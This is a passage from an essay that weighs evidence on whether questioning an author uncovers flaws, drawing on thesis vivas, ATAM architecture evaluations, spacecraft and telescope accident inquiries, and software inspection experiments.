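Examining a thesis on paper has drawbacks unrelated to testing the candidate. A British supervisor who had examined for an Australian university asked for major revisions, invited the internal examiner to get in touch, and heard nothing back. In Britain the two would have met. Some of the viva's value may therefore come from making the examiners talk to each other, which they could do without the candidate.

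A viva can also catch an examiner's misreading of the thesis, because the candidate is there to correct it. Several candidates in the same study said that a thesis has no room for everything they did, and that an examiner might mistake an omission for ignorance. One of them knew beforehand that the external examiner was concerned about some theoretical points and omissions, and gave a strong justification for those choices.

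Most of Poole's respondents wanted to keep the viva, though several would let examiners waive it when they thought it unnecessary. One would abolish it, arguing that examiners could send their queries in writing. Written queries may be a reasonable substitute when the aim is to find flaws in the work, since a candidate with a week to answer can reread the chapters and check the data. They are a worse test of the candidate's understanding, because the candidate can also look up the answer or ask a supervisor.

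Melbourne's new compulsory viva will eventually let researchers make a comparison within one university. They could check whether examiners' requests change between their first assessment and the final result, and whether the theses examiners receive have fewer inconsistencies than before. It will still be difficult to separate the viva's effect from other changes over the same years.

### When a sound thesis gets a bad viva

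A candidate can stumble for reasons unrelated to the thesis. One examiner in the study of ten vivas was surprised that some candidates struggled with fairly gentle questions. Poole cites earlier writers who warn against treating quick thinking as intellectual competence, since some people need time to work through a problem.

Nerves can also hide a real weakness. One of the observed vivas became tense when the candidate disagreed with some of the proposed corrections. An examiner said afterwards that in other circumstances they might have pushed the candidate harder on some points. That was humane, and the examiners still required the corrections they had agreed in advance. But if examiners drop a line of questioning out of kindness, they won't learn how the candidate would have answered.

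Examiners also misjudge candidates because of language and manners. One of Poole's interviewees described a Japanese candidate who could not bring herself to challenge the examiners' authority and hardly spoke, so they wrongly concluded that she had not understood the questions. The same interviewee had seen non-native English speakers misunderstand a question and answer a different one, and others irritate an examiner by showing too little deference. Examiners can speak slowly and rephrase a question without making it easier.

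According to Powell and Green, some universities allow examiners to refuse a doctorate because of a poor oral performance even when the thesis is satisfactory. This rule can be defended only as a way to certify the person, since the thesis itself is satisfactory.

Examiners are partly to blame. One of Poole's interviewees had seen friction in about four of some sixty vivas and attributed it to an examiner being pompous, aggressive or arrogant. Poole also cites the education researcher Ronald Barnett's estimate that maverick examiners cause trouble in about 5% of vivas. Both figures are impressions, and neither covers less visible problems. Jackson and Tinkler report that some examiners have used the viva to block a line of research or pursue a grudge, and that some academics had worked with a co-examiner who clearly had not read the thesis properly. They also quote a history professor who,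 early on, wanted to send a thesis back for revision but passed it under pressure from the other examiner and the supervisor. The professor has since always decided on a position before the meeting. Doing so helps an examiner resist pressure from colleagues, but it may also make the examiner slower to change their mind when the candidate says something new.

Jackson and Tinkler (2001), in *Back to basics*, found disagreement about the purpose of the viva in university policies and among academics and candidates. This disagreement can also affect the result. Two conscientious examiners could hear the same hesitant answer, and one might take it as a reason to doubt the candidate while the other gives it little weight because the thesis has already answered the question.

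Some universities appoint an independent chair or record the viva. Jackson and Tinkler studied both measures at Lancaster University and found that examiners usually considered them useful. In *Student Experience of Viva* (2025), a presentation of survey results, 64.7% of examiners wanted training for chairs. A chair can stop a bully or ask for a clearer question, but a chair from outside the subject will have trouble telling whether a confident answer is wrong.

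Candidates have few ways to correct a bad decision. Stephenson and Jackson note in *Student experiences of the closed-door PhD and Doctorate level viva voce* that a British candidate can fail solely on the examiners' judgment and cannot appeal on the grounds that an examiner behaved badly or lacked expertise. They cite a survey of institutions in 32 countries, 87% of which allowed candidates to appeal the final decision.

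## What do design and architecture reviews find, and what have they missed?

Design reviewers leave better records than thesis examiners because they usually write down each problem they find. Researchers have sorted and counted some of these lists, and the results suggest that structured questioning is good at finding things a team never considered, including some places where the parts of a system don't fit together. The lists can't show what the reviewers missed, and the best evidence on that comes from accident inquiries, which have described serious mismatches that remained after years of review.

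### How ATAM works

The Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) and has used it to evaluate systems since 1998. Evaluators from outside the project work out with the system's owners which situations matter most, then ask the architect to explain how the design would handle each one. They don't try to read the whole design.

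*A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* describes an evaluation that NASA commissioned in 2000. The system, ECS, processes data from Earth-observing satellites and distributes it to scientists. It had been running since early 1999, but the project manager was concerned about how it would cope with far more data as NASA launched more satellites, and he wanted to find any flaws before then.

The evaluators began with a small group from the project, who presented the system's goals. The architect gave an overview of the design and helped list its main approaches, such as spreading the data over several sites. Each approach gave the evaluators something to ask about, such as whether data held at several sites could become inconsistent.

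The group then turned the goals into scenarios. Each scenario names an event, the conditions in which it happens, and a measurable response. One performance scenario was a search of Landsat satellite data that finds 100 items in 30 seconds or less under normal operations. The project's staff scored each scenario 10, 20 or 30 for importance and again for difficulty, and added the two scores to decide which scenarios to examine first.

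Next, the architect walked through the highest-ranked scenarios while the evaluators asked questions. The evaluators recorded risks, meaning design decisions that might cause trouble, and decisions that looked safe. They also marked tradeoff points, where a choice helps one quality and harms another, and sensitivity points, where a small change to the design would strongly affect how well the system meets a goal.

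A second meeting brings in more of the people who use, run or depend on the system. They propose scenarios of their own, usually 30 to 60, merge those that overlap, and vote. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios. If a popular scenario concerns a quality missing from the first group's list, the evaluators record a possible risk that the architect overlooked it. After more walk-throughs, they group the risks into themes and show which of the owner's goals each theme threatens.

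### A walk through one scenario

One of the ECS scenarios scored 60, the maximum. In it, operators had less than eight hours to install a new version of the program that served scientific data, with changes to the data types it handled. The update had to leave other subsystems unaffected and let scientists keep searching and ordering data.

The architect described seven steps: shut the system down, back up and check the database, install the new code, change the settings, patch the database, check it again, and restart. Shutting the system down is hard to reconcile with the requirement to keep searches available. The evaluators recorded that ECS had no second set of databases to keep running during an upgrade.

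The architect also explained that the new version would keep the same interfaces, so the change would not affect other programs. Further discussion showed that the interfaces would accept data in the same form as before, but the data might have a different meaning, for instance if someone had changed the unit of measurement. ECS had a way to mark such changes in meaning, but the developers had bypassed it. The evaluators recorded the risk that two programs could exchange data successfully but interpret it differently, producing wrong results undetected by the system.

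This is close to the kind of questioning that could expose the double payment. NASA's loss of a spacecraft to a mismatch of units less than a year earlier may have helped. The evaluators recorded seven risks from this scenario. They had found a way for a mismatch to occur, but did not report that any ECS program had actually misread a unit.

The scenario about the 30-second search produced a more definite result. The architect estimated how long each stage would take, and several of the estimates were over 30 seconds on their own. Together they added up to far more than the target.

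In another ATAM evaluation, SEI staff found a clearer global flaw in a US Army system for directing troops on the battlefield. The commander's computer acted as the server, one soldier's computer was its only backup, and all messages were encrypted. Each choice was sensible, but these two computers exchanged far more data than any other pair. An enemy could therefore identify them from the volume of radio traffic, without decrypting anything, and attack both. Adding backups would hide the pattern, but keeping them fully up to date would use more of the slow radio channel that all the computers shared. The evaluators noticed the problem while considering speed and survival together. The contractor had proposed no scenarios about either at the first meeting.

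*A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* acknowledges that finding risks depends on the evaluators' experience as well as the method. Its authors usually aim to analyze only five to ten scenarios in detail, so they are likely to miss a flaw that none of those scenarios involves. The paper also describes an evaluation that nearly failed because one scenario contained two different situations, and the participants kept switching between them without realizing it.

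Another weakness is that evaluators may depend on the architect's word. They can evaluate a design with little documentation as long as the architect can speak with authority and the client understands that the evaluation is based on the architect's account. *Architecture Reviews* (Schwanninger and Buschmann, 2007), a set of Siemens training slides, lists reliance on documents and on statements from personally involved people as a drawback of ATAM and similar methods. It recommends also looking at code, demonstrations and test reports.

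### What the evaluators found in 18 systems

*Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) analyzed the final reports of 18 ATAM evaluations from 2000 to 2005. Twelve of the systems were for the US Department of Defense, two were for another government agency, and four were commercial. The reports contained 99 risk themes, each summarizing a group of related risks.

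The researchers separated risks of omission from risks of commission. An omission is a decision the team never made or an investigation it never did. In one system, nobody had defined an overall architecture covering the applications, what they had in common, and the framework they ran on. A commission is a decision that could cause trouble, such as choosing an operating system that couldn't keep programs out of each other's memory. That choice forced the developers to build a complicated layer on top of the operating system. Boeing used the same rules to sort 28 risk themes from its own evaluations.

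| Type of risk theme | SEI | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 57 (58%) | 16 (57%) |
| Commission | 25 (25%) | 11 (39%) |
| Neither | 17 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 99 | 28 |

Two independent sortings of the SEI themes agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). It is therefore unlikely that omissions predominate only because of how one person read the reports.

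Questioning seems well suited to finding omissions. A reader can study a document without noticing that a topic is missing, unless they already expect to see it. But an architect who is asked what happens when a network link fails may reply that nobody has thought about it yet. The examiner can find the gap this way without catching a contradiction, as long as the architect is candid.

However, many omissions are not global flaws. If a team never measured the speed of one component, that component may still fit well with everything else. A global flaw can also be either an omission or a commission. The double payment is an omission if nobody considered slow replies, and a commission if someone chose the 10-second limit knowing that the ledger could take 15 seconds.

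The researchers also sorted the themes by subject. The category closest to global flaws, "big picture", covers problems that arise because nobody has an overall view of the system. Examples include designing applications and their infrastructure separately, without paying enough attention to how they interact, and concentrating on what the system does while neglecting qualities such as speed and reliability. Boeing had a similar category for systems whose software architecture was undefined.

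Big-picture themes appeared in at most half of the 18 evaluations. Only four of the 15 categories appeared in more than half: performance, requirements, needs the team had not recognized, and the organization's awareness of what the architecture would require of it. But problems with how the parts fit together also appeared under other headings, including integration, the division of functions between components, and inconsistencies between diagrams. Bass and colleagues could not publish the full set of themes because of confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how many described parts that clashed and how many described a team that had never checked whether the parts fit.

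The 18 systems were not a random sample, because someone had to hire the SEI and the system had to be large or complex enough to justify the cost. Bass and colleagues acknowledge that their clients may have already suspected severe risks or had projects that were pushing the limits of technology. Reviews of ordinary business systems might produce fewer or different themes.

The evaluators' findings also depended on their expertise. The teams often included performance experts, who tended to look for problems in their own field, and the researchers give this as one reason performance themes were so common. A team of security experts might have found a different mix of themes in the same systems.

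Nobody counted what the evaluators missed. The 99 themes average between five and six per evaluation, which could be nearly everything worth finding or a small fraction of it. Having two teams examine the same system separately would give an estimate of the misses. If each team found six risks and three appeared on both lists, each team would have caught half of what the other found, which suggests about 12 risks in all. This assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. If some are so obscure that both teams tend to miss them, the real total is higher, and global flaws may well be among those missed.

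### Whether the findings mattered later

A review is more useful if it finds problems that would have become expensive later. The longest record comes from AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories began reviewing software architectures in the late 1980s. Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997), in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*, report that the company had carried out about 300 full evaluations, all on projects of at least 700 staff days. The average evaluation took 70 staff days. Project managers believed that the evaluations had reduced project costs by 10% on average.

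On these figures, an evaluation breaks even on a project of 700 staff days, because 10% of 700 is 70. If both figures also held for a project of 7,000 staff days, a 70-day evaluation would save 700 days. But the 10% is the managers' estimate, and it depends on what would have happened without the evaluation, which none of them could observe. A comparison with similar projects that had no evaluation would be more convincing, but Abowd and colleagues don't offer one.

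Participants in two workshops on architecture evaluation told stories about what reviews had found. Early analysis of a system for transferring money between banks showed that it could handle $50 billion a night, half of what its owners wanted. Another evaluation found that a retail system would have trouble handling peak orders, and that no amount of extra hardware could fix the problem. Other stories were about projects without reviews, including a customer accounting system that should have taken two years to rewrite. After seven years, its developers had built it three times and it still had not met its performance goals. The people telling these stories included managers of evaluation programs and consultants who sold evaluations, so they had more reason to remember the successes.

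Some of the benefit also came from preparing for the review, as it may with a viva. Abowd and colleagues note that developers often misunderstand the assumptions behind one another's components, and that preparation reveals many of these problems.

*Architecture reviews* (Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues, 2005) describes how the practice developed over the following decade, including at Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T had spun off. The paper values the reviews for finding problems before they become costly and for giving senior managers timely information. It also observes that a poor architecture can reflect a poorly organized project, with bad communication and decisions. This fits the SEI's data, in which many themes were about the organization rather than the software.

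Dedolph, a consultant who teaches the Bell Labs method, gives early architecture reviews part of the credit for how telephone switches in the World Trade Center's basement performed after the collapse. The switches identified which lines still worked and kept connecting calls for several days on backup power. The reviews may deserve that credit, but one system can't show how much they contributed compared with good engineers, testing and experience with earlier switches.

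Starting with known defects and working back to the reviews is more informative. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues did this at one Lucent unit in *Systematic Improvement of Technical Reviews in Large-Scale Systems Development*, and found that technical reviews could have caught many of the defects that developers discovered late. The reviews covered more than architecture, so the result doesn't show how often questions about a whole design fail, but it does show that regular reviews can miss defects they could have caught.

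None of these studies followed the risks listed in an architecture review to see which ones the team fixed, which later caused trouble, and which never mattered. Bass and colleagues compared their categories with a published list of reasons why software projects fail and found considerable overlap, which they took as a sign that ATAM findings have some predictive value. The overlap is weak support, because broad categories such as badly defined requirements would match almost any list of what goes wrong. They also mention that many of the failed projects had already received negative reviews, so in those cases the reviewers were right but their reviews did not prevent the failure.

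### Ariane 501

Accident inquiries start from a known flaw and can establish who reviewed what. They can't show how often reviews miss flaws, because they examine only failures. Hindsight also makes the question reviewers should have asked seem more obvious than it was.

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. An inquiry board chaired by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion and used software from Ariane 4. One function in that software aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed an interrupted countdown to be restarted quickly on Ariane 4, but the function served no purpose after liftoff on Ariane 5.

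The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to extreme positions.

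The software was incompatible with Ariane 5's trajectory, although each had looked fine by itself. Engineers had deliberately left one of the software's number conversions unprotected to save computing time, after concluding, correctly for Ariane 4, that the number would stay within limits. The project partners then agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the requirements for the unit that ran the software, so a reviewer who compared the unit with its specification would have found no conflict. The inquiry board recognized that the reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems, but found that they had not fully analyzed the limits of this software, and named the review process as a contributing factor in the failure.

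A reviewer could have exposed the mismatch by asking how large this number would get during an Ariane 5 launch and what the unit would do if it exceeded the limit. Probably no single person could have answered on the spot, because the software engineers knew the limit and other engineers knew the trajectory. But both groups belonged to the program and could have found the answer together by calculation or simulation. When investigators later ran the software with Ariane 5's trajectory, it failed as it had in flight.

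A vaguer question, such as whether the conversion was safe, would have helped less, because a software engineer could have sincerely cited the Ariane 4 analysis in reply. The inquiry board recommended including outsiders in reviews and having reviewers judge the substance of such arguments, rather than just confirm that a check had been done.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on September 23, 1999, as it arrived at Mars. Ground software written by Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, calculated the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The navigation software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory treated the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit the interface specification required. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor. They had planned for the spacecraft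 to pass about 226 kilometers above Mars, but it came within about 57 kilometers, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

NASA's investigation board found that the navigators who flew the mission had joined shortly before launch. They would use the thruster data, but they had not taken part in the preliminary or critical design review, or in testing the ground software. *A Case Study in Applying the ATAM* warns that if an important group is missing, the results may look satisfactory but have a gap that nobody can see.

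The navigators' presence might not have been enough to catch the error, because the design was right. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program didn't follow it. If a reviewer had asked which unit the file used, an engineer who knew the specification would have said newton-seconds, and everyone in the room could have agreed, even though the software used a different unit.

Later, once the program existed, a reviewer could usefully have asked the programmers and navigators to follow one thruster firing from the spacecraft to the navigators' estimate, using an actual output file, and to work out by hand what number the file should contain. The two teams could have done this together. The investigation board found that nobody had properly tested the file against its specification.

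The navigators did notice during the flight that the thruster data didn't match what they were seeing. They raised the matter by email and in conversation instead of through the formal procedure for reporting anomalies, so nobody had to answer them, and the problem was still unresolved when the spacecraft reached Mars. This is one argument for the written requests and agreed responses that NASA uses in its design reviews.

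### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope sent back blurred pictures after its launch in April 1990 because its main mirror had the wrong shape. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror about a decade earlier, using an optical instrument called a reflective null corrector to check how closely the surface matched the design. One lens in the instrument was 1.3 millimeters out of position, so the workers polished the mirror very precisely to a shape that was about two micrometers too flat at the edge.

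An investigation board led by Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found that two other instruments had revealed the error before launch. Perkin-Elmer's staff dismissed those results because they considered the reflective null corrector more accurate. The board concluded that the division that made the mirror had worked in isolation, which let staff discount conflicting data without a review. Competition, costs and deadlines had also kept some test results from people qualified to interpret them.

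One instrument's measurements matched the mirror's intended shape, but those from two others did not. A reviewer could have exposed the conflict by asking whether all the measurements agreed. Unlike the engineers on Ariane, the people in the workshop could have answered immediately. But the reviewers did not have the full data, and managers who had never seen the conflicting results could have honestly answered yes.

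Even a frank answer might have reassured a reviewer. The staff would have said that the other two instruments were less precise, which they reasonably believed. The reviewer would then have had to ask how they knew that the best instrument was set up correctly. They had measured the position of the lens carefully, but the measurement was wrong and they had not confirmed it independently. Technicians had also needed to insert spacers to get the lens into what they thought was the right place. This was a clue to the error, but a reviewer would have had to learn about the spacers before asking about them.

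### Boards that approve changes

The best-known evidence about standing boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program now at Google that surveys people who build and run software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams that needed a manager or an outside board to approve their changes delivered software more slowly and took longer to restore service after a failure, while their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failures.

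These are associations in survey answers, so they don't establish that the boards caused the delays. A bank that has had several serious outages may create an approval board because its systems are fragile, and then keep having outages for the same reason. Still, if approval boards prevented many failures, the surveys would probably show some sign of it.

The DORA findings are about approving changes, not questioning architects about their designs. A change approval board typically decides whether finished work can go live. Its members may have a short summary and several other requests to consider at the same meeting. They are unlikely to ask why the payment service waits 10 seconds, or to spend an hour tracing a charge. The research therefore gives reason to doubt that requiring an outsider's consent makes software safer, but it doesn't measure what a careful examiner could learn from the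 architect. An architecture review board that spends its meetings approving summaries may well have the same weakness.

The ATAM results also don't show what a typical architecture review board finds. ATAM evaluators are trained outsiders who spend days with a project. Schwanninger and Buschmann estimate that an evaluation takes 30 to 40 person-days for the evaluators and as many again for the project team. *Software Architecture Review* (2009), a survey of practice, found that most respondents evaluated architectures informally, relying on experience, and rarely used reviewers from outside the project. Inside reviewers cost less and know the system better, but they may share the assumption that needs questioning, as the engineers who trusted the Ariane 4 analysis did.

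## Does a live exchange find more than careful reading?

Reviewers may notice some problems while reading alone, find others when they meet, and learn of the rest from the author. Thesis examiners don't separate these sources when they recall a viva, although the reports they write beforehand could help distinguish them. Software engineers have studied most closely whether meetings find more problems than reading alone, because meetings take up a lot of developers' time.

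They studied inspections, in which each reviewer first examines a document or piece of code alone. The reviewers then meet, normally with the author, to go through it, and the author fixes the defects afterwards.

### How much the meeting adds

In 1993, Lawrence Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories measured what share of the defects found in design inspections first came up at the meeting. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995) reports that the share averaged about 5% across 20 inspections. On average, reviewers had found the other 95% before they met.

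A later AT&T study measured more than 100 code inspections in much the same way and got an average of 33%. Many meetings turned up nothing new, while in some the share was as high as 80%. McCarthy and colleagues found no simple explanation for the difference between the two studies, but developers told them that people used their reading time differently. Some tried to find the defects beforehand and used the meeting mainly to tell the author about them. Others read mostly to get familiar with the code and searched for defects at the meeting. A team that postpones its search will find more defects at the meeting, but not necessarily more in total.

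Reviewers often found new defects in meetings without the help of discussion. The researchers had suitable notes for 40% of the code inspections, and in those, only 30% of the meeting's new defects emerged during or immediately after a visible group discussion. If that held for all the inspections, discussion would account for about 10% of all defects (30% of the 33% first found in meetings). Reviewers may have found many of the other new defects in meetings just because they were looking at the code a second time. The 10% figure is rough, since something said early in a meeting can help a reviewer notice a defect much later.

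Because authors normally attend inspection meetings, the 5% and 33% also include any defects reviewers found through the author's answers. Both figures cover defects of every kind, so they don't show how many were global flaws.

### Replacing the meeting with more reading

McCarthy and colleagues tested the idea of a second look with 21 graduate students in teams of three. The students inspected two software requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 defects in the water-level document and 26 in the cruise-control document. These defects were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them.

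The teams used three procedures. In the first, members read only to prepare, without taking notes, and then met to search for defects. In the second, they searched alone and then met to combine their findings and look for more. In the third, they searched alone twice and never met, and the researchers combined their lists. Each team was supposed to inspect both documents, using a different procedure for each, but one team dropped out partway because a member was ill.

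| Procedure | Water-level defects found | Cruise-control defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare alone, then search in a meeting | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |
| Search alone, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Search alone twice, no meeting | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |

Across both documents, teams that never met found 46% of the defects, compared with 23% for those that searched before meeting and 19% for those that only prepared. These averages exaggerate the difference, because most inspections without a meeting were of the water-level document, whose defects were easier to find under every procedure. Teams that never met also did better on each document separately, but half the results in the table come from a single team. The researchers said they needed more data before drawing firm conclusions.

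Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?* (1997) reports that when the experiment was later repeated with 27 professional developers, inspections without meetings again found more defects. This was because, in the second session, people reading alone found more new defects than people in a meeting did.

Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, ran an experiment with 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, though meetings may still have a modest benefit that 24 groups were too few to detect. Porter and Johnson, who had worked independently, later collaborated to reconcile their results in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*. Porter's experiment favored a second reading over a meeting, while Johnson's found no significant difference in the number of defects, so neither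 supports holding a meeting just to find more defects.

A meeting can even reduce the number of genuine defects a team reports. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that members of 31 teams found individually in a requirements document with those each team reported after meeting. The combined individual lists were significantly better for every class of defect, so the teams must have dropped more genuine defects in their meetings than they discovered.

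Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment and Porter's work both support the view that meetings were better at removing false alarms. In *A Metric for Questions and Discussions Identifying Concerns in Software Reviews*, Wakimoto and Morisaki (2022) found that false alarms made up between 20% and 80% of reported defects in the earlier studies that gave a figure. If half of 40 reports are false, removing the false ones saves the author from investigating 20 problems that don't exist.

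Reading alone is still not enough. Even the students who searched twice missed more than half of the known defects. Porter and Votta report that in a separate experiment at Lucent, two teams inspecting the same code found few defects in common, which suggests that each missed many.

### Whether some defects need a discussion

Meetings could still be worthwhile if they were especially good at finding global flaws. A reviewer who knows the payment service and another who knows the ledger might together find a flaw that neither would have found alone. An average over all defects could hide this advantage.

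McCarthy and colleagues looked for defects that teams were more likely to find if they met. They identified nine among the 42 water-level defects and three among the 26 cruise-control defects. But some such differences would occur by chance, and the researchers' simulations suggested that a meeting would have to make a defect about 1.5 times as likely to be found before they could distinguish the difference from chance. When Porter and Votta included the professional developers, they found no evidence that teams that met found any specific defects more often.

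The researchers could not predict which defects a meeting should help reviewers find. They could have tested global flaws directly by marking, before the comparison, which defects involved a conflict between separate parts of the document. Johnson and Tjahjono's main comparison also used total defects. The study of 31 teams divided defects by severity, but that doesn't identify global flaws, because a severe defect can be a single wrong number.

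The requirements documents in the student experiment were also short, at 24 and 31 pages. One person can read either document and still remember the beginning by the end. Questioning an author is most attractive when the work is too long for anyone to do that.

The students also couldn't question the documents' authors, who were not at the meetings. The experiment compared reading alone with talking to other readers, so it did not test what happens when someone asks the author to trace a payment.

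### Making the reviewers answer the questions

Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, kept the author involved but reversed the roles. The designers write questions that the reviewers must answer from the design documents. The Naval Research Laboratory had used this method for several years while redeveloping the flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft.

Parnas and Weiss thought conventional reviews were shallow largely because of how they were organized. Reviewers received a huge pile of documents three or four weeks ahead and read as much as they could, which was often very little. Many were administrators with no training in software development. At the review, the designers gave a tutorial and waited for someone to object. Everybody was responsible for the whole design, so no part got concentrated attention, and a reviewer who hadn't understood something could avoid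 embarrassment by keeping quiet. The meeting was also too large for anyone to pursue a detailed point.

They wanted to find global flaws, among other errors. In one of their examples, two statements in a design are based on different assumptions about the direction in which an angle is measured. Each statement may look reasonable, but the design won't work.

To make such conflicts easier to find, the designers list the assumptions behind each module, or separate part of the program. One module of the A-7E software could report whether the system was in a particular mode, such as one used for navigation. One of its listed assumptions was that the system changes modes instantaneously. If the designers had left that out, a reviewer comparing the list with the module's functions should have asked what the module would report halfway through a change. The list repeats information already implicit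 in the design, which gives the reviewer something to check the design against.

Each reviewer then gets a questionnaire suited to their expertise. Someone who knows an aircraft's instruments checks whether the assumptions would still hold for a replacement instrument. A programmer checks whether the assumptions and functions agree, answering questions such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer, the reviewer has to find the relevant assumptions and decide whether they are sufficient. If the designers instead asked whether any assumption justified the function, the reviewer could say yes without reading the document.

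The same approach could expose the double payment without any input from the author. A reviewer asked which statement in the ledger's specification makes it safe to retry a charge after 10 seconds will look for a guarantee that the ledger commits a charge within 10 seconds, cancels it, or recognizes the repeat. The specification allows 15 seconds and guarantees neither of the other two. A reviewer asked only whether the retry is safe may well say yes, since retrying is a common precaution.

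In this kind of review, reviewers answer questionnaires and may have to defend their answers, as an author does under cross-examination. After reading the completed questionnaires, the designers meet the reviewers individually or in small groups and talk until both sides understand the issues, even if they still disagree. This makes it harder for an author who talks well to hide a flaw, because the reviewers have already had to look for evidence in the documents.

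Letting designers choose the questions creates a different weakness. An engineer who has never thought about slow replies is unlikely to ask about them, and one who is in a hurry to ship can leave the question out. Standard questions reduce this risk because designers don't need to suspect a particular function to ask about it. The A-7E questionnaire included the same questions for every function: under what conditions could a program use it, and which assumptions described those conditions? Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people to review the design as a whole, in case the questionnaires had missed something. This matters for global flaws because the main reviews covered the design in sections. One large module had 23 submodules, and reviewers examined each submodule's interface separately.

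Parnas and Weiss write that they found many more errors than they would have found in a conventional review. They based this judgment on their experience of the project. They didn't give the same design to a conventional panel, and they reported no error counts. They had also changed other parts of the review, including the documents, the choice of reviewers and the size of the meetings, so the questions may account for only part of any improvement.

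Porter and Votta describe a controlled experiment that supports one part of the method, giving each reviewer a specific task. The reviewers were 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, working in 23 teams. Some followed a procedure designed to find a particular class of defect, while others used a general checklist or no set method. Teams using the specific procedures found a larger share of the defects. Their members were better at finding the defects they had been told to look for and no worse at finding others. The checklist was no better than having no set method. But the reviewers were following researchers' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions written by a work's own designers would be as useful.

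### Do reviewers' questions lead to defects?

Wakimoto and Morisaki separated reviewers' questions that raise a concern about a possible defect from those that ask for information, such as which chapter contains the glossary. In one of their examples of a useful question, a program stores a value and reads it back later, and the reviewer asks whether another program can interrupt it and change the value in between. If it can, the two programs conflict even though each may look correct on its own. From the question, reviewers know where to look for this global flaw.

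The most direct evidence cited comes from an earlier study of code review, in which about half of some 470 questions helped reviewers find defects. That is a high success rate for questions that may take a minute to ask, but it doesn't show how many of those defects the reviewers would have found by reading further instead.

Wakimoto and Morisaki also studied whether reviewers' questions predicted the defects that remained for testers to find. They used records from 25 embedded-software projects at a Japanese company, some of them safety-critical. When a question uncovered a real defect, the company recorded it as a defect. To avoid counting it twice, the researchers left such questions out of their main analysis and counted only those whose concern turned out to be unfounded.

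Their model predicted the number of defects found in testing, relative to the amount of code:

Q = 1.71 + 2.53*p*₁ + 0.42*p*₃ − 9.68*p*₄

Here *Q* is the predicted number and *p*₁ is the proportion of reused code. *p*₃ is the number of unfounded questions relative to the amount of code, and *p*₄ is their share of all unfounded questions and genuine defects from the reviews. More unfounded questions for the same amount of code were associated with more defects in testing, but a larger share of unfounded questions was associated with fewer defects.

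The two effects oppose each other whenever a reviewer asks another unfounded question. If a review finds 10 genuine defects for a given amount of code, and the number of unfounded questions rises from one to two, the model predicts about 0.3 fewer defects in testing. If the review finds 40 genuine defects, the same extra question raises the prediction by about 0.2. A manager couldn't use this result to decide whether reviewers should ask more or fewer questions.

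The questions may not have caused either effect. The researchers found that some review materials had contained few defects to begin with. Reviewers had caught almost all of them quickly and had time left to ask about other possible problems. In those projects, good work probably led to more questions, rather than the other way around. With only 25 projects, the coefficients could also differ considerably at another company.

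### When reviewers need the author

Reviewers can find a conflict between two written statements without the author's help. For example, a reader who asks the right question can find the angle measured in two directions, or a 10-second retry combined with a 15-second commit. Trying to explain the design may also lead the author to notice the conflict, but the inspection experiments did not test this.

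Questioning the author helps more when the document doesn't contain the answer. Wakimoto and Morisaki give the example of a function that receives information it never uses. The programmer may have forgotten to write the code that uses it, or may have kept the unused input so that older programs would still work. The code looks the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to ask the programmer. ATAM evaluators likewise ask the architect about things a design document leaves out.

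An author can also clear up false alarms quickly, but reviewers should ask for evidence before they drop a concern. In the student experiment, when team members searched alone first, their team's final report still omitted about 5% of the defects they had found, even though no author was there to dispute them.

Reviewers can often get these answers without a meeting. At Lucent, Porter and Votta helped build a web-based system in which reviewers shared their findings as they worked and the author could start repairs immediately. Early results suggested it shortened inspections by about 25% with no apparent loss in effectiveness. A live conversation is more useful when each question depends on the previous answer, as in the trace of the slow payment, or when the examiner wants to know what the author can explain without looking it up.

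## Can someone defend work they do not understand?

A student who hands in a program written by an AI system or a friend may understand little of it, even if the program is good. Such students are useful for testing whether questioning reveals understanding, because an examiner who can't tell them apart from students who understand their programs has little reason to trust any author's fluent answers. Much of the evidence comes from programming courses, partly because a teacher can run a program to see whether it works and then ask the student to explain it.

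### Students explaining their own programs

Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in an online JavaScript course in Finland about programs they had just submitted. The course was for working adults, some with years of experience in software. The researchers collected the answers in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

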